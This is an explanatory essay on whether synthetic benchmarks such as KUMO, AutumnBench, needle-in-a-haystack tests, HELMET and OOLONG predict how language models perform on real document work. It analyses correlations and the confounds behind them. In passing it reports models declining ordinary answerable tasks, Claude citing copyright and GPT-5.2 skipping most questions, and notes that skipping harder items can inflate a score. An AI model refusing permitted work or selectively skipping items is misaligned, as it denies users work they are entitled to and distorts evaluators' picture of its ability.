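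A language model proposes the settings, which include chemistry, education, music and fantasy, and lists the possible truths, actions and outcomes for each. To make a game, a program samples some of the truths and marks one as correct. It then uses a SAT solver, which finds combinations that satisfy logical conditions, to choose actions and outcomes that eliminate every wrong answer and never the right one. Finally, a language model turns the logic into a readable guidebook and checks it for mistakes. The answer is certain at the logical stage, but a badly written guidebook could still mislead the player.

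An easy KUMO game has 4 possible truths and 6 actions, and a hard one has 12 truths and 16 actions. Lin and colleagues tested 23 models on both levels in five settings and compared the results with scores on three other benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, the reasoning part of LiveBench, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. The correlations (Pearson's r) were higher for the hard games than for the easy ones, and some exceeded 0.9. Lin and colleagues conclude that KUMO evaluates reasoning reliably, and treat the correlations as evidence that the benchmark is relevant to real-world use.

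The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The 23 models ranged from 3 billion parameters to several hundred billion, and some of the smallest often failed to give an answer the grader could read. The resulting low scores can raise Pearson's r by themselves. If KUMO and MMLU-Pro each correlated at 0.95 with general capability, they would correlate at 0.90 with each other even if they shared no specific skill. Lin and colleagues do not report partial correlations.

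The high correlation between KUMO and MMLU-Pro scores fits the paper's interpretation a little awkwardly. KUMO supplies a guidebook so that a model doesn't need outside knowledge, whereas MMLU-Pro is an exam that requires a lot of it. Both require reasoning, so some correlation is not surprising, but one this high is at least as easy to explain by some models being better overall.

The weaker correlation with LongBench v2 supports Lin and colleagues' case better. They suggest that it is lower because LongBench v2 emphasises long texts, while KUMO emphasises reasoning. If general capability fully explained the correlations, and all three benchmarks reflected it equally well, the three correlations would be about the same. But the correlations alone can't rule out that LongBench v2 is a noisier test or reflects general capability less well. All three are also benchmarks, so even a perfect correlation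 wouldn't show how well KUMO predicts models' performance on actual work.

Some results within KUMO are harder to explain by general capability. For nearly all the models, success varied between settings with their logical structure, meaning which truths the same actions could distinguish. A model's overall strength is the same in every setting, so it can't account for these differences. The differences suggest that the games test something about deduction, but not that it matters for other tasks.

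Lin and colleagues also tested whether a developer could inflate a model's score by training it on KUMO. They trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on perfectly played games from one part of the medical setting. The models then did well on that part and fairly well on the rest of the medical setting, but badly in other settings, with near-random results in the fantasy one. Training on easy games improved performance on hard ones only a little.

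Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that KUMO resists overfitting, which seems right for training on a single setting. However, the generator is public, and a developer could train on a hundred settings. The experiment also shows that training can break a correlation, since a high score in the medical setting no longer meant that the trained model was good at deduction in general. Testing the trained models on MMLU-Pro as well would have shown whether improvement at KUMO brings any improvement elsewhere, which a correlation across 23 models cannot establish.

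### AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report one high correlation and one low one in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured cells on a grid. They wrote each world's rules by hand in a special programming language, so they know the answers even though no generator sampled the worlds. A model first explores a world without a goal and can reset it any number of times. It then has to fill in a hidden part of the grid, detect when a rule changes, or bring the grid into a given state.

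In an appendix, Warrier and colleagues compare the results with published scores on other tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from software projects, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American school pupils. These are the six models with scores on all three, in per cent:

| Model | AutumnBench | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 75.6 | 94.2 |
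| o3 | 27.5 | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 35.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 53.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |

AutumnBench has a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.26 with AIME. Warrier and colleagues argue that software engineering, like AutumnBench, involves learning how an environment behaves by interacting with it, while competition mathematics does not. If general capability alone explained the correlations, both should be high, provided that both benchmarks reflected it equally well. A test that predicts performance on the similar task but not the dissimilar one therefore gives stronger evidence that it measures something more specific than general capability.

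The contrast depends almost entirely on one model, Qwen3, which comes last on AutumnBench and second on AIME. Without it, AutumnBench's correlation with AIME rises to 0.70 and its correlation with SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.80. With only five models, that difference is too small to support a theory. Across all six models, SWE-bench Verified and AIME correlate with each other at only 0.26, so any test that ranked these models much as SWE-bench Verified does would have shown a low correlation with AIME, whether or not it involved exploring worlds.

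The scores are also not very precise. Each model tried each of the 129 problems once, and the gap between the two Gemini models on AutumnBench is less than one problem. If those two models swapped places, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified would be 0.94.

GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, can serve as a rough control for general capability. Five of the six models have a GPQA score. Among these five, AutumnBench correlates at 0.90 with SWE-bench Verified and at 0.70 with GPQA, and SWE-bench Verified correlates at 0.90 with GPQA. Holding GPQA fixed barely lowers the correlation between AutumnBench and SWE-bench Verified, from 0.90 to 0.87. This is weak evidence, because GPQA is only one exam and, with five models, the 95 per cent interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.56 to above 0.99.

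The correlations also vary widely between tasks. Scores for filling in the hidden part of the grid correlated at 0.99 with SWE-bench Verified and scores for reaching a given state at 0.90, but scores for noticing a changed rule correlated at only 0.26. Warrier and colleagues explain that noticing a change requires a kind of reasoning that existing benchmarks don't directly test. They may be right, but they calculated sixteen correlations, including one of 1.00 based on three models, and with samples this small some were bound to come out high and others low. They also advise caution about the individual figures. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study to test.

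### When the reason for a correlation matters

A defender of synthetic tests might reply that if synthetic scores predict natural ones, a forecaster can use them without knowing why, just as a shoe shop can roughly guess from children's shoe sizes which of them can read. Suppose a company wants to cut twenty models down to five before it pays for expensive trials on its own documents. Any test that reflects general capability will help, and a planted-answer test is cheap.

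This reply seems correct, but accepting it means dropping the second and third steps of the argument. It also changes the baseline for the synthetic test. Published scores on general benchmarks also reflect general capability and are free to look up, so the company needs to know whether the synthetic test improves on them.

The reason for the correlation matters when the forecaster's models differ from those in the original study. For example, they may be close in overall strength, as the last five candidates for a job usually are. The test in the worked example above, which ordered 80 per cent of random pairs correctly, would then be nearly useless.

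Predicting one test score from another can also fail for specialised models. Qwen3's results in the table are what one would expect from a model much stronger at competition mathematics than at software work, and a prediction of its SWE-bench score from its AIME score would have been badly wrong. A specialised model's scores on two tests should rise or fall together if the tests share a specific skill, but its score on one may be a poor guide to the other if only general capability connects them.

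The most serious case is a model whose developer has trained it on the synthetic task. For example, training raised the scores of Lin and colleagues' small Qwen models in one setting without making them much better at the same game elsewhere. A score that used to reflect general capability will stop reflecting it once some developers train on the task and others don't. The old correlation doesn't show this because it comes from models that nobody had trained in this way.

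### Giving every model the same preparation

Unequal preparation is also a problem for ordinary benchmarks. Developers use different training data, which they often don't publish, and some models will have seen far more material resembling a given test than others have. Zhang and colleagues asked how models would rank if they all had the same preparation. In their method, called train-before-test, they train each model further on a benchmark's training questions, which are separate from the test questions, before testing it on that benchmark.

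Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 61 models from six families, with at most 14 billion parameters, and to 24 benchmarks in subjects such as language understanding, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models. Each training run went through the data five times, and they repeated it at three learning rates (settings for how much the model changes at each step). They then tested the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

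Without the extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. With it, tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76 per cent of pairs of models before the training and about 88 per cent after it. Benchmarks that had seemed unusual gained the most. The average tau between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

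The original tau of 0.52 shows about as much agreement as Epoch's median rank correlation of 0.73, since for normally distributed scores it corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as only modest agreement and Epoch describes its own as a high degree of agreement, but the studies differ mainly in what their researchers had hoped to find.

The share of variance in the first principal component also rose, from 70 to 86 per cent. Among the Qwen models alone it reached 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call such a table "essentially rank one", which means that a single number for each model nearly determines all its scores. In symbols, the score of model i on benchmark j is roughly

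score(i, j) ≈ m(j) + a(i) × b(j)

where m(j) is the average score on the benchmark, b(j) is how strongly the benchmark responds to the general factor, and a(i) is the model's position on it. The value of a(i) tended to rise with the computing power used in the model's original training.

In their explanation, a model's score ordinarily reflects both its general potential and its preparation for that particular test. Equal training removes most of the differences in preparation, so the remaining differences in score mostly reflect potential. On this view, some of the smaller components that earlier researchers interpreted as separate abilities may have reflected which models had been trained for which tests.

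The extra training might itself have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers, all from 2025 and newer than the models. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, perplexity before the extra training correlated with benchmark scores after it, with an average tau of 0.78. The training therefore seems to have revealed an ordering that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the average tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to instruction tuning, which improves benchmark scores but makes ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

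The results may not carry over to the strongest models or to long tasks. The models were all small. The oldest, GPT-2 and Pythia, were far weaker than the rest, and including them raises the agreement between any two tests. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write out an answer, and the others were mostly multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the training had gone wrong, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. This is understandable, but it favours benchmarks on which the method works.

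Most importantly, few people give a model thousands of practice questions before they use it. These results are encouraging for people who plan to train a model on their own data, since they should care about its potential and almost any benchmark would give them a similar ranking. But when people use a model as it comes, its performance also depends on how well it has already been prepared, including any gaps in that preparation. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use.

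Their method of giving models equal practice would be easy to apply to planted-answer tasks, because a generator can supply as many practice questions as needed. It would also remove the advantage of developers who had already trained on the task. But if the models then ranked the same as on every other benchmark, the planted task would have no special connection with the natural one. A test of counting words would predict performance in legal research just as well as a test of finding clauses in contracts would. To show that a synthetic task predicts something general benchmarks don't, an evaluator has to find models that it ranks differently from those benchmarks, and then show that their scores on the natural task differ in the same way.

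## Needle-in-a-haystack scores and long-document work

To answer a question about one clause in a long contract, a model has to find the clause, which is roughly what a needle-in-a-haystack test measures. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *HELMET* that developers of long-context models mostly reported needle scores, sometimes with a few other datasets that varied by developer. Needle tests were practical because a generator can produce a text of any length, while most natural datasets were too short. In one popular collection, the longest government report had about 33,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), but leading models already accepted 128,000.

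### The needle test and its relatives

The plain version, which Garrett Kamradt popularised, uses essays as the haystack. The evaluator repeats it with texts of different lengths and with the fact at different depths, because models often find a fact more easily in some places than in others. *RULER*, the test by Hsieh and colleagues with the "magic numbers", has thirteen tasks, of which eight are needle tests of some kind:

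| Task | What the generator hides | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle (three versions) | One key with one value, in essays or repeated sentences | The value |
| Multi-key (three versions) | The wanted key among other keys | The value of the right key |
| Multi-value | One key with four values | All four values |
| Multi-query | Four keys with one value each | All four values |
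| Variable tracing | A chain of assignments, such as X1 = 12345 and later X2 = X1 | Every variable with a given value |
| Counting (two versions) | Words that occur at different rates | The most frequent words |
| Question answering (two versions) | A passage with the answer among other passages | The answer |

The multi-key versions vary widely in difficulty. The easiest adds three needles with the wrong keys to the essays. In the two harder versions, the haystack consists entirely of needles, so only the key distinguishes the answer from the other lines.

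### HELMET

Yen and colleagues wanted to know whether scores on such tests predict performance on more realistic ones. They tested 59 models, nearly all from 2024 or earlier, at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. (K here means 1,024, so the longest texts have 131,072 tokens, about as many as a novel.) Besides a set of synthetic recall tasks, they used six kinds of task made from natural material:

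- In retrieval-based question answering, the model gets a factual question and a large number of Wikipedia passages, one or two of which contain the answer.
- In re-ranking, it gets a query that somebody typed into the search engine Bing and has to list the ten most relevant passages in order.
- In citation, it writes a longer answer and names the supporting passage after each sentence.
- In long-document question answering, it answers questions about novels and film scripts.
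- In summarisation, it summarises a novel or the documents of a lawsuit.
- In many-shot learning, it sees hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, with numbers in place of the labels' names, and has to label a new one.

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the synthetic and realistic tasks at 128K tokens, across 35 instruction-tuned models. The correlation with each realistic task was at most 0.8 for the plain needle test and below 0.85 for the average *RULER* score. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8. Retrieval-based question answering was a better predictor, and scores on HotpotQA, which requires models to combine two passages, had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels.

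Yen and colleagues call the needle test's correlations weak. These correlations are about what one would expect from two tests with no special connection, since the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection was 0.73. The choice of models probably raised them, too, because the 35 include several made for much shorter texts. The original Llama-3-8B, for example, handles 8K tokens and scored 0.0 at summarising novels. Models like this fail nearly everything at 128K tokens, which raises the correlation between any two tests.

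One can check this with the scores that Yen and colleagues print for 22 instruction-tuned models whose makers claim a window of at least 128K tokens. These are the rank correlations at that length:

| Realistic task | With synthetic recall | With retrieval-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-document questions | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Re-ranking | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Summarisation | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Citation | 0.55 | 0.58 |
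| Many-shot learning | 0.23 | −0.08 |

The recall scores in this table come from four tasks that are harder than the plain needle test. Yen and colleagues selected these tasks because they correlated well with the realistic ones.

For comparison, two of the natural tasks, long-document questions and summarisation, correlate at 0.73 across the same 22 models. Retrieval-based questions therefore predict natural-task scores about as well as another natural task would, and synthetic recall predicts them somewhat less well. Many-shot learning scores follow a different pattern. No single test could predict all five columns of scores, because the columns do not all correlate closely with one another.

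With 22 models, each of these correlations is quite uncertain, and a single model can change them a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.7 on synthetic recall but 12.6 on long-document questions, the lowest of any model. Without it, the correlation between those two tasks rises from 0.55 to 0.71, while the correlation between synthetic recall and retrieval-based questions barely changes. Yen and colleagues read Claude's answers and found that it often ignored the required format, leaving out citation markers or answering a question when the task was to rank passages. Sometimes it declined to answer because of copyright, and some answers ran past the length limit. They argue, reasonably, that a model that doesn't follow instructions deserves a low score, but such a score isn't evidence of how well Claude reads.

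Scores on natural tasks also contain grading errors. Researchers used to grade summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. On summaries of novels at 128K tokens, GPT-4o got a ROUGE score of 17.0 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 17.3. When Yen and colleagues had a model check each claim against the reference summary, the scores were 32.9 and 15.3. One Mistral model repeated a single sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times and still got a ROUGE score of 12.3. A poor correlation between a needle test and ROUGE scores might therefore reflect errors in ROUGE rather than in the needle test.

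Yen and colleagues' evidence that their own benchmark ranks models well also has a weakness. People had not ranked long-context models on a large scale, so they relied on the expectation that a larger model in a family beats a smaller one. *RULER* puts Llama-3.1-8B above Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash above Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they count both results against it. The expectation is usually correct, but a test of general capability would meet it even if it measured nothing about long texts.

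### Perfect scores and near-zero scores

Yen and colleagues argue that the needle test's correlations are low mainly because it doesn't distinguish well between models. At 128K tokens, most models find either nearly every needle or almost none.

This limits the correlation however good the test is. Suppose a share p of the models pass and the rest fail, and the natural test gives every model a different score. Even if every model that passes does better on the natural test than every model that fails, Spearman's rho can't be higher than about

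√[3p(1 − p)]

The highest rank correlation a pass-or-fail test can achieve is 0.87 if half the models pass and 0.69 if four-fifths do, so a correlation approaching 0.8 is close to the maximum. The plain needle test may separate capable models from incapable ones almost perfectly without showing how models rank within either group.

Seven models whose scores Yen and colleagues compare at 128K tokens show how much variation a perfect score can hide:

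| Model | Plain needle test | Retrieval-based questions | Re-ranking | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

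Five of the seven models have perfect needle scores. Among these five, re-ranking scores range from 5.9 to 50.0, and only GPT-4o can cite its sources with any success. A company that wanted cited answers from a large document collection could not have used the needle test to choose among them.

The two models that failed have almost the same needle score but are at opposite ends of the other columns. Qwen2-57B was trained on texts of up to 32K tokens and relies on a mathematical adjustment to handle longer ones. Its needle score was perfect up to 32K and then fell to 87 and 36. At 128K it could do almost nothing else either. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the seven at re-ranking, which is hard to do without finding things in the text.

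Gemini's failure probably had little to do with retrieval. It scored 91.0 on the set of four harder recall tasks, and 100 on a pass-key test of similar length in another benchmark, ∞Bench. One of the four recall tasks uses the same kind of essays as the plain needle test and asks for four numbers instead of one. Even if Gemini had perfect scores on the other three, it must have scored at least 64 on this one to average 91.0. A model that finds four numbers in the essays more often than it finds one is not failing to see them. A refusal, a blocked response or an answer in an unexpected form would explain the result better, although the scores can't show which of these happened. (In a separate comparison Yen and colleagues give Gemini's needle score as 45.3, so it was not very stable either.)

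### Distracting near-matches

A sentence about a magic number stands out among essays about start-up companies. The clause a lawyer needs is harder to pick out of a contract, because it is surrounded by other clauses, several of which may concern the same subject. A model might therefore pass the plain needle-in-a-haystack test, which doesn't require it to choose between similar passages, and still fail on real documents.

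Yen and colleagues compared two of *RULER*'s multi-key tasks and found that the one with a haystack made of needles correlated better with realistic tasks than the one with three extra keys among essays. Models' scores on it were also spread between 0 and 100 instead of clustered at the two ends. The researchers drew a similar conclusion about retrieval-based questions. For these, they used a search system to pick passages that were related to the question but did not contain the answer, while some earlier researchers had used random passages.

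These results don't show how much of the improvement is due to the distractors. A haystack of distractors is harder, so it separates the models better, and better separation raises the correlation even if distractors have no special importance. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would have to compare how well this test and one that is equally hard for another reason, such as greater length, predict the natural scores.

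Adding near-matches also doesn't guarantee that a test will rank models correctly. In one ∞Bench task, the model looks up a random key among many others. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0 and Llama-3.1-70B only 2.6, although both had perfect scores on the pass-key test. On Yen and colleagues' tasks, the larger model was ahead in re-ranking, summarisation, citation and questions about long documents. The harder lookup therefore separated two models that had tied on the pass-key test, but put them in the wrong order for most purposes.

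Retrieval-based question answering, the best predictor in the study, is partly a planted-answer task. Yen and colleagues take a question with a known answer, put the passage containing the answer at one of six evenly spaced positions, and fill the rest of the text with passages that lack it. The question and passages are natural, but the evaluator chooses where the answer goes. So planting the answer does not by itself seem to make needle tests poor predictors.

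### Shared wording

In a pass-key test, the question and the needle both contain the words "pass key" and the rest of the text doesn't, so a model can find the answer by matching words. But people who ask about a document often don't know its wording. For example, a tenant who asks whether she can have a dog may need a clause about "domestic animals".

Modarressi and colleagues designed the NoLiMa test (2025) to remove this clue. Bertsch and colleagues describe it as a semantic equivalent of the needle test, meaning that the needle matches the question in meaning but not in wording.

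A training experiment in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) gives some idea of how much a model can learn from practice at literal matching. In one task, the model gets ten documents and a key point, and must name the two documents that support that point. The supporting sentences may word the point quite differently. Zhao and colleagues also made a symbolic version, in which the documents are lists of random four-character strings and the model must name the two lists that contain a given string.

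Before any training, Llama-3-8B had an F1 score of 0.40 on the real task. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing answers. Training on the lists of strings raised the score to 0.54, and training on real examples raised it to 0.81. For Mistral-7B the three scores were 0.07, 0.18 and 0.40. For both models, training on matching identical strings gave about a third of the improvement that real examples gave. Part of the shortfall may have causes other than wording, since random strings also lack the other features of ordinary language.

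Synthetic examples in English did much better. A language model wrote simplified versions of the key points and put them among other points on the same topic. Training on these examples raised the two scores to 0.79 and 0.38, almost as high as training on real data. Replacing the other points with repeated sentences about grass and sky lowered the scores to 0.65 and 0.28. This is stronger evidence than the correlations above that near-matches matter, because only the text around the key points changed.

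### Combining the whole text

In all the needle tests so far, the answer is in one place or a few. If someone asks what customers complained about most in a year of messages, no single message contains the answer. *OOLONG*, the benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues with the *Dungeons & Dragons* transcripts, tests this kind of question. It has a synthetic part and a real one.

The synthetic part uses short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as spam and ordinary messages, or news stories by topic. The generator strings these together, adds a date and a user number to each, and leaves out the categories. The questions cover, for example, which category is most common, how many texts of some kind certain users wrote, or whether a category became more frequent after a given date. To answer, the model has to classify each text and then count. The generator computes the correct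 answers from the omitted categories. A wrong count gets partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so being off by two earns 0.56 of a point.

The real part asks about dice rolls and spells in one or more episodes of the show, with questions that Bertsch and colleagues wrote themselves. These are the average scores of ten of the twenty models, with each model's rank among all twenty:

| Model | Synthetic part | Real part |
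|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7 (1st) | 57.9 (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 70.8 (2nd) | 47.0 (3rd) |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7 (3rd) | 34.6 (6th) |
| o3 | 62.4 (4th) | 36.7 (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2 (5th) | 36.8 (4th) |
| o4-mini | 56.7 (6th) | 27.1 (11th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 (7th) | 52.2 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.3 (10th) | 34.4 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1 (19th) | 32.0 (8th) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 (20th) | 20.2 (13th) |

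The rank correlation between the synthetic and real parts is 0.77 across all twenty models. Some models can't accept the longest texts, and Bertsch and colleagues give them zero at those lengths on both parts, which might have raised the correlation. But scores on texts of similar length (64K tokens for the synthetic part and 55K for the real one) give a correlation of 0.75.

Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, lower the correlation to 0.77 from the 0.91 found without them. They rank last on the synthetic part and in the middle on the real one. Both reason at great length before they answer, and on the synthetic part they try to label every text in turn and run out of room. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's attempts, and 56 per cent contained no answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on questions it might well have been able to answer.

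Something similar happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked second on the real part and seventh on the synthetic one. At 256K tokens, it reached its limit while still reasoning on 64 per cent of the synthetic questions. Google's interface then returns nothing, which counts as zero. This problem did not occur with the real transcripts. Among the top seven models on the synthetic part, the rank correlation between the two parts is 0.32, but it rises to 0.77 without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

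GPT-5.2, by contrast, often skipped questions. At 256K tokens it attempted 32 per cent of the synthetic questions and got 53 per cent of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 45 per cent of those right. GPT-5.2's overall score was therefore less than half of GPT-5's. If it skipped questions at random, it was slightly better than GPT-5 at answering them, but it may have skipped the harder ones, which would make it look better than it was.

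The synthetic questions therefore predict well how models rank on the real ones, provided the models answer both. Answering the synthetic questions requires nearly every line of the text, whereas the transcripts contain a lot of chatter that a model can skip, and this difference in density triggers the long reasoning. If evaluators reported the share of unanswered questions beside the score, readers could see which models had this problem.

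Two further experiments by Bertsch and colleagues confirm that combining information is the hard part. When they gave four models the category of each text, leaving only the finding and counting, scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. When they gave GPT-5 a search tool for the transcripts instead of the full text, its score fell by 16 points on single episodes and 18 on pairs, even though the search tool made the system good at finding passages, which is the skill that needle tests measure.

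### Why synthetic practice partly transfers

If training a model on needle tests helps it with document work, or the reverse, the two probably have something in common. Zhao and colleagues looked for a mechanism the two might share. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to handle 32K tokens instead of 8K, using either real examples or one of several kinds of synthetic ones.

Besides the task with ten documents, the researchers used questions whose answer is in one of many paragraphs, and questions that need three facts from different paragraphs. In the synthetic examples, the needle was either a realistic sentence or a simplified one with made-up names, and the text around it was either varied prose or repeated filler. Each task also had a purely symbolic version, similar to looking up entries in a dictionary.

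Synthetic training helped much more on some tasks than on others. On the three-fact questions, Llama scored 0.22 without training, 0.41 after training on the best synthetic examples, and 0.45 after training on real ones. On the single-paragraph questions, the best synthetic examples raised its score only from 0.45 to 0.49, while real ones raised it to 0.83. Making the synthetic examples more realistic did not reliably improve scores. The most realistic ones lowered Llama's score on the single-paragraph questions from 0.45 to 0.31.

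To explain these differences, Zhao and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the hundreds of small components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text as it writes. Earlier researchers had found that a few heads, which they called retrieval heads, specialise in copying relevant information from the text. Zhao and colleagues scored each head on how much it does this, and compared the scores after synthetic training with those after real training.

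Models trained on synthetic examples developed largely the same retrieval heads as models trained on real ones. Synthetic examples that led to worse results on the real task tended to produce fewer of these heads. The more closely a model's retrieval scores across its heads matched those of a model trained on real examples, the better it did on the real task. The researchers also took heads that mattered in both a model that had learnt the task well and one that had learnt it badly, and copied them from the stronger model into the weaker one. The weaker model improved, which is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that these heads contribute to performance.

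They conclude that having the right retrieval heads is necessary for doing well but not sufficient. This would explain why a low needle score predicts failure on long documents better than a high score predicts success. A model without working retrieval heads will fail at both tasks, while a model with them will find needles but may still fail at documents because it can't compare passages, add things up or cite its sources. The evidence comes from two small models and three tasks that all require retrieval, so we can't infer much from it about tasks such as summarising, and functions may be distributed differently among the heads of a much larger model.

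### Newer tests

OpenAI's MRCR, a 2025 successor to the needle test, addresses the near-match problem directly. The haystack is a long conversation, written by GPT-4o, in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing and repeats some requests two, four or eight times. The model has to reproduce, say, the second poem about a certain subject, so the distractors are as similar to the needle as possible. Bertsch and colleagues class the text as realistic but the questions as unrealistic, because people rarely need to identify a poem by its order in a conversation.

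Even a harder needle test like MRCR can be misleading. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but much worse than GPT-5 on the synthetic part of *OOLONG*, because it declined to answer so many questions. MRCR gives models no reason to decline, since its task is always clearly possible.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only natural documents, in English and Chinese, from 8K to 256K tokens long. Language models drafted the 1,500 questions and experts checked them. Of the 46 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 73.4, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are not the current limit. Models with equal needle scores differed widely on this benchmark. GPT-4o scored 49.4, Llama-3.1-70B 32.1 and Llama-3.1-8B 20.1, although all three had found every needle in Yen and colleagues' tests.

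Chen and colleagues also labelled each question by whether its answer depends on one part of the document or the whole. Models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions about the whole document. Average scores were above 80 for retrieving and ranking passages, and 58 for grouping and counting. The gap between needle tests and *OOLONG* therefore also appears in natural documents, but it is smaller.

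Length affected the best models less than one might expect from synthetic tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on documents of 8K tokens and 71.8 on documents of 256K. On the synthetic part of *OOLONG*, its score fell from 88 at 8K to 25 at 128K. Someone with only the synthetic scores would have wrongly advised against giving Gemini 2.5 Pro most long documents.

Six models appear in both *OOLONG* and *LongBench Pro*: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of Qwen3-4B. This allows a small comparison of more recent models than Yen and colleagues had. The models' scores on *LongBench Pro* have a rank correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the real part of *OOLONG* and 0.66 with their scores on the synthetic part, as one would expect if natural tasks predict each other better than synthetic tasks predict them. With only six models, however, the 95 per cent intervals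 are about 0.54 to 0.99 for the real part and −0.33 to 0.96 for the synthetic part, so the difference could easily be chance. Neither correlation accounts for general capability, and a plain exam might have ordered these six models just as well.

### Needle tests as a pass-or-fail check

The best defence of needle tests is that they were meant to screen out weak models, not to rank good ones. A model that can't find a sentence can't use it, so a model that fails can be ruled out and one that passes is worth testing further. Despite their criticism, Yen and colleagues kept some synthetic tasks as a "sanity check" during development.

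Their scores mostly support this. Of the 22 models with context windows of 128K tokens, seven scored about 50 or lower on synthetic recall at that length. On retrieval-based questions, none of those seven scored above 47, while fourteen of the other fifteen scored at least 55. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were unusual. On questions about long documents, none of the seven scored above 39, while twelve of the other fifteen did.

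The check applies only to tasks that depend on finding particular places in the text. Ministral-8B had the lowest recall score, 12.8, but scored 84.4 on many-shot learning, higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 79.4. When a text contains thousands of examples, a model can miss most of them and still learn the pattern from the rest.

A low needle score can also understate how well a model handles long documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have failed a check that required, say, 90 per cent on the plain needle test, but it was among the best models in the study. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.7 on ∞Bench's pass-key test and 2.2 on its multiple-choice questions about novels. Its multiple-choice score rose to 42 when Yen and colleagues improved the prompts and added two worked examples. Before rejecting a model, it makes sense to read some of its failed answers and try the test again with different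 instructions. This takes little effort, because anyone can see whether an answer contains the right number.

Passing a needle test is a very lenient standard, even for judging how much text a model can handle. Qwen2-57B still had a perfect needle score at 32K tokens, but its re-ranking score had fallen from 53.3 at 8K to 22.3 at 32K, and was zero at 128K. An evaluator can treat the length at which a model starts to miss needles as an upper limit on safe document length, and expect the real limit to be considerably shorter for anything harder than looking up a fact.

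## Test questions generated from real documents and images

In Yen and colleagues' study of long texts, the best predictor of how models performed on document tasks was a set of real questions about real Wikipedia passages. Few organisations have questions with checked answers about their own files, even an insurer with a million pages of policies. Evaluators therefore often use real documents and have a language model write the questions and answer key. They call this grounding, because every answer should follow from a particular passage.

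### From a passage to a question

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A program splits each document into sections. A language model lists topics in each section that would make hard questions, then writes one question per topic, with the answer and an explanation of why it is right. For example, from a paragraph about the war between Britain and France in the 1750s, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a question asking in which year French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with four years to choose from. The paragraph gives the year as 1757. The models under test don't see the paragraph, so a model can write questions that it couldn't answer without the paragraph.

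*YourBench* (2025), a free tool for making such tests, also requires the model that writes the questions to quote the sentences that support its answers. A program then checks that the quotations occur in the document and discards near-duplicate questions. Annotators judged 2,000 of the resulting questions and found about 85 per cent valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document alone. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of their own questions and found 111 completely correct. Because faults are this common, differences between models that all score above 90 per cent mean little.

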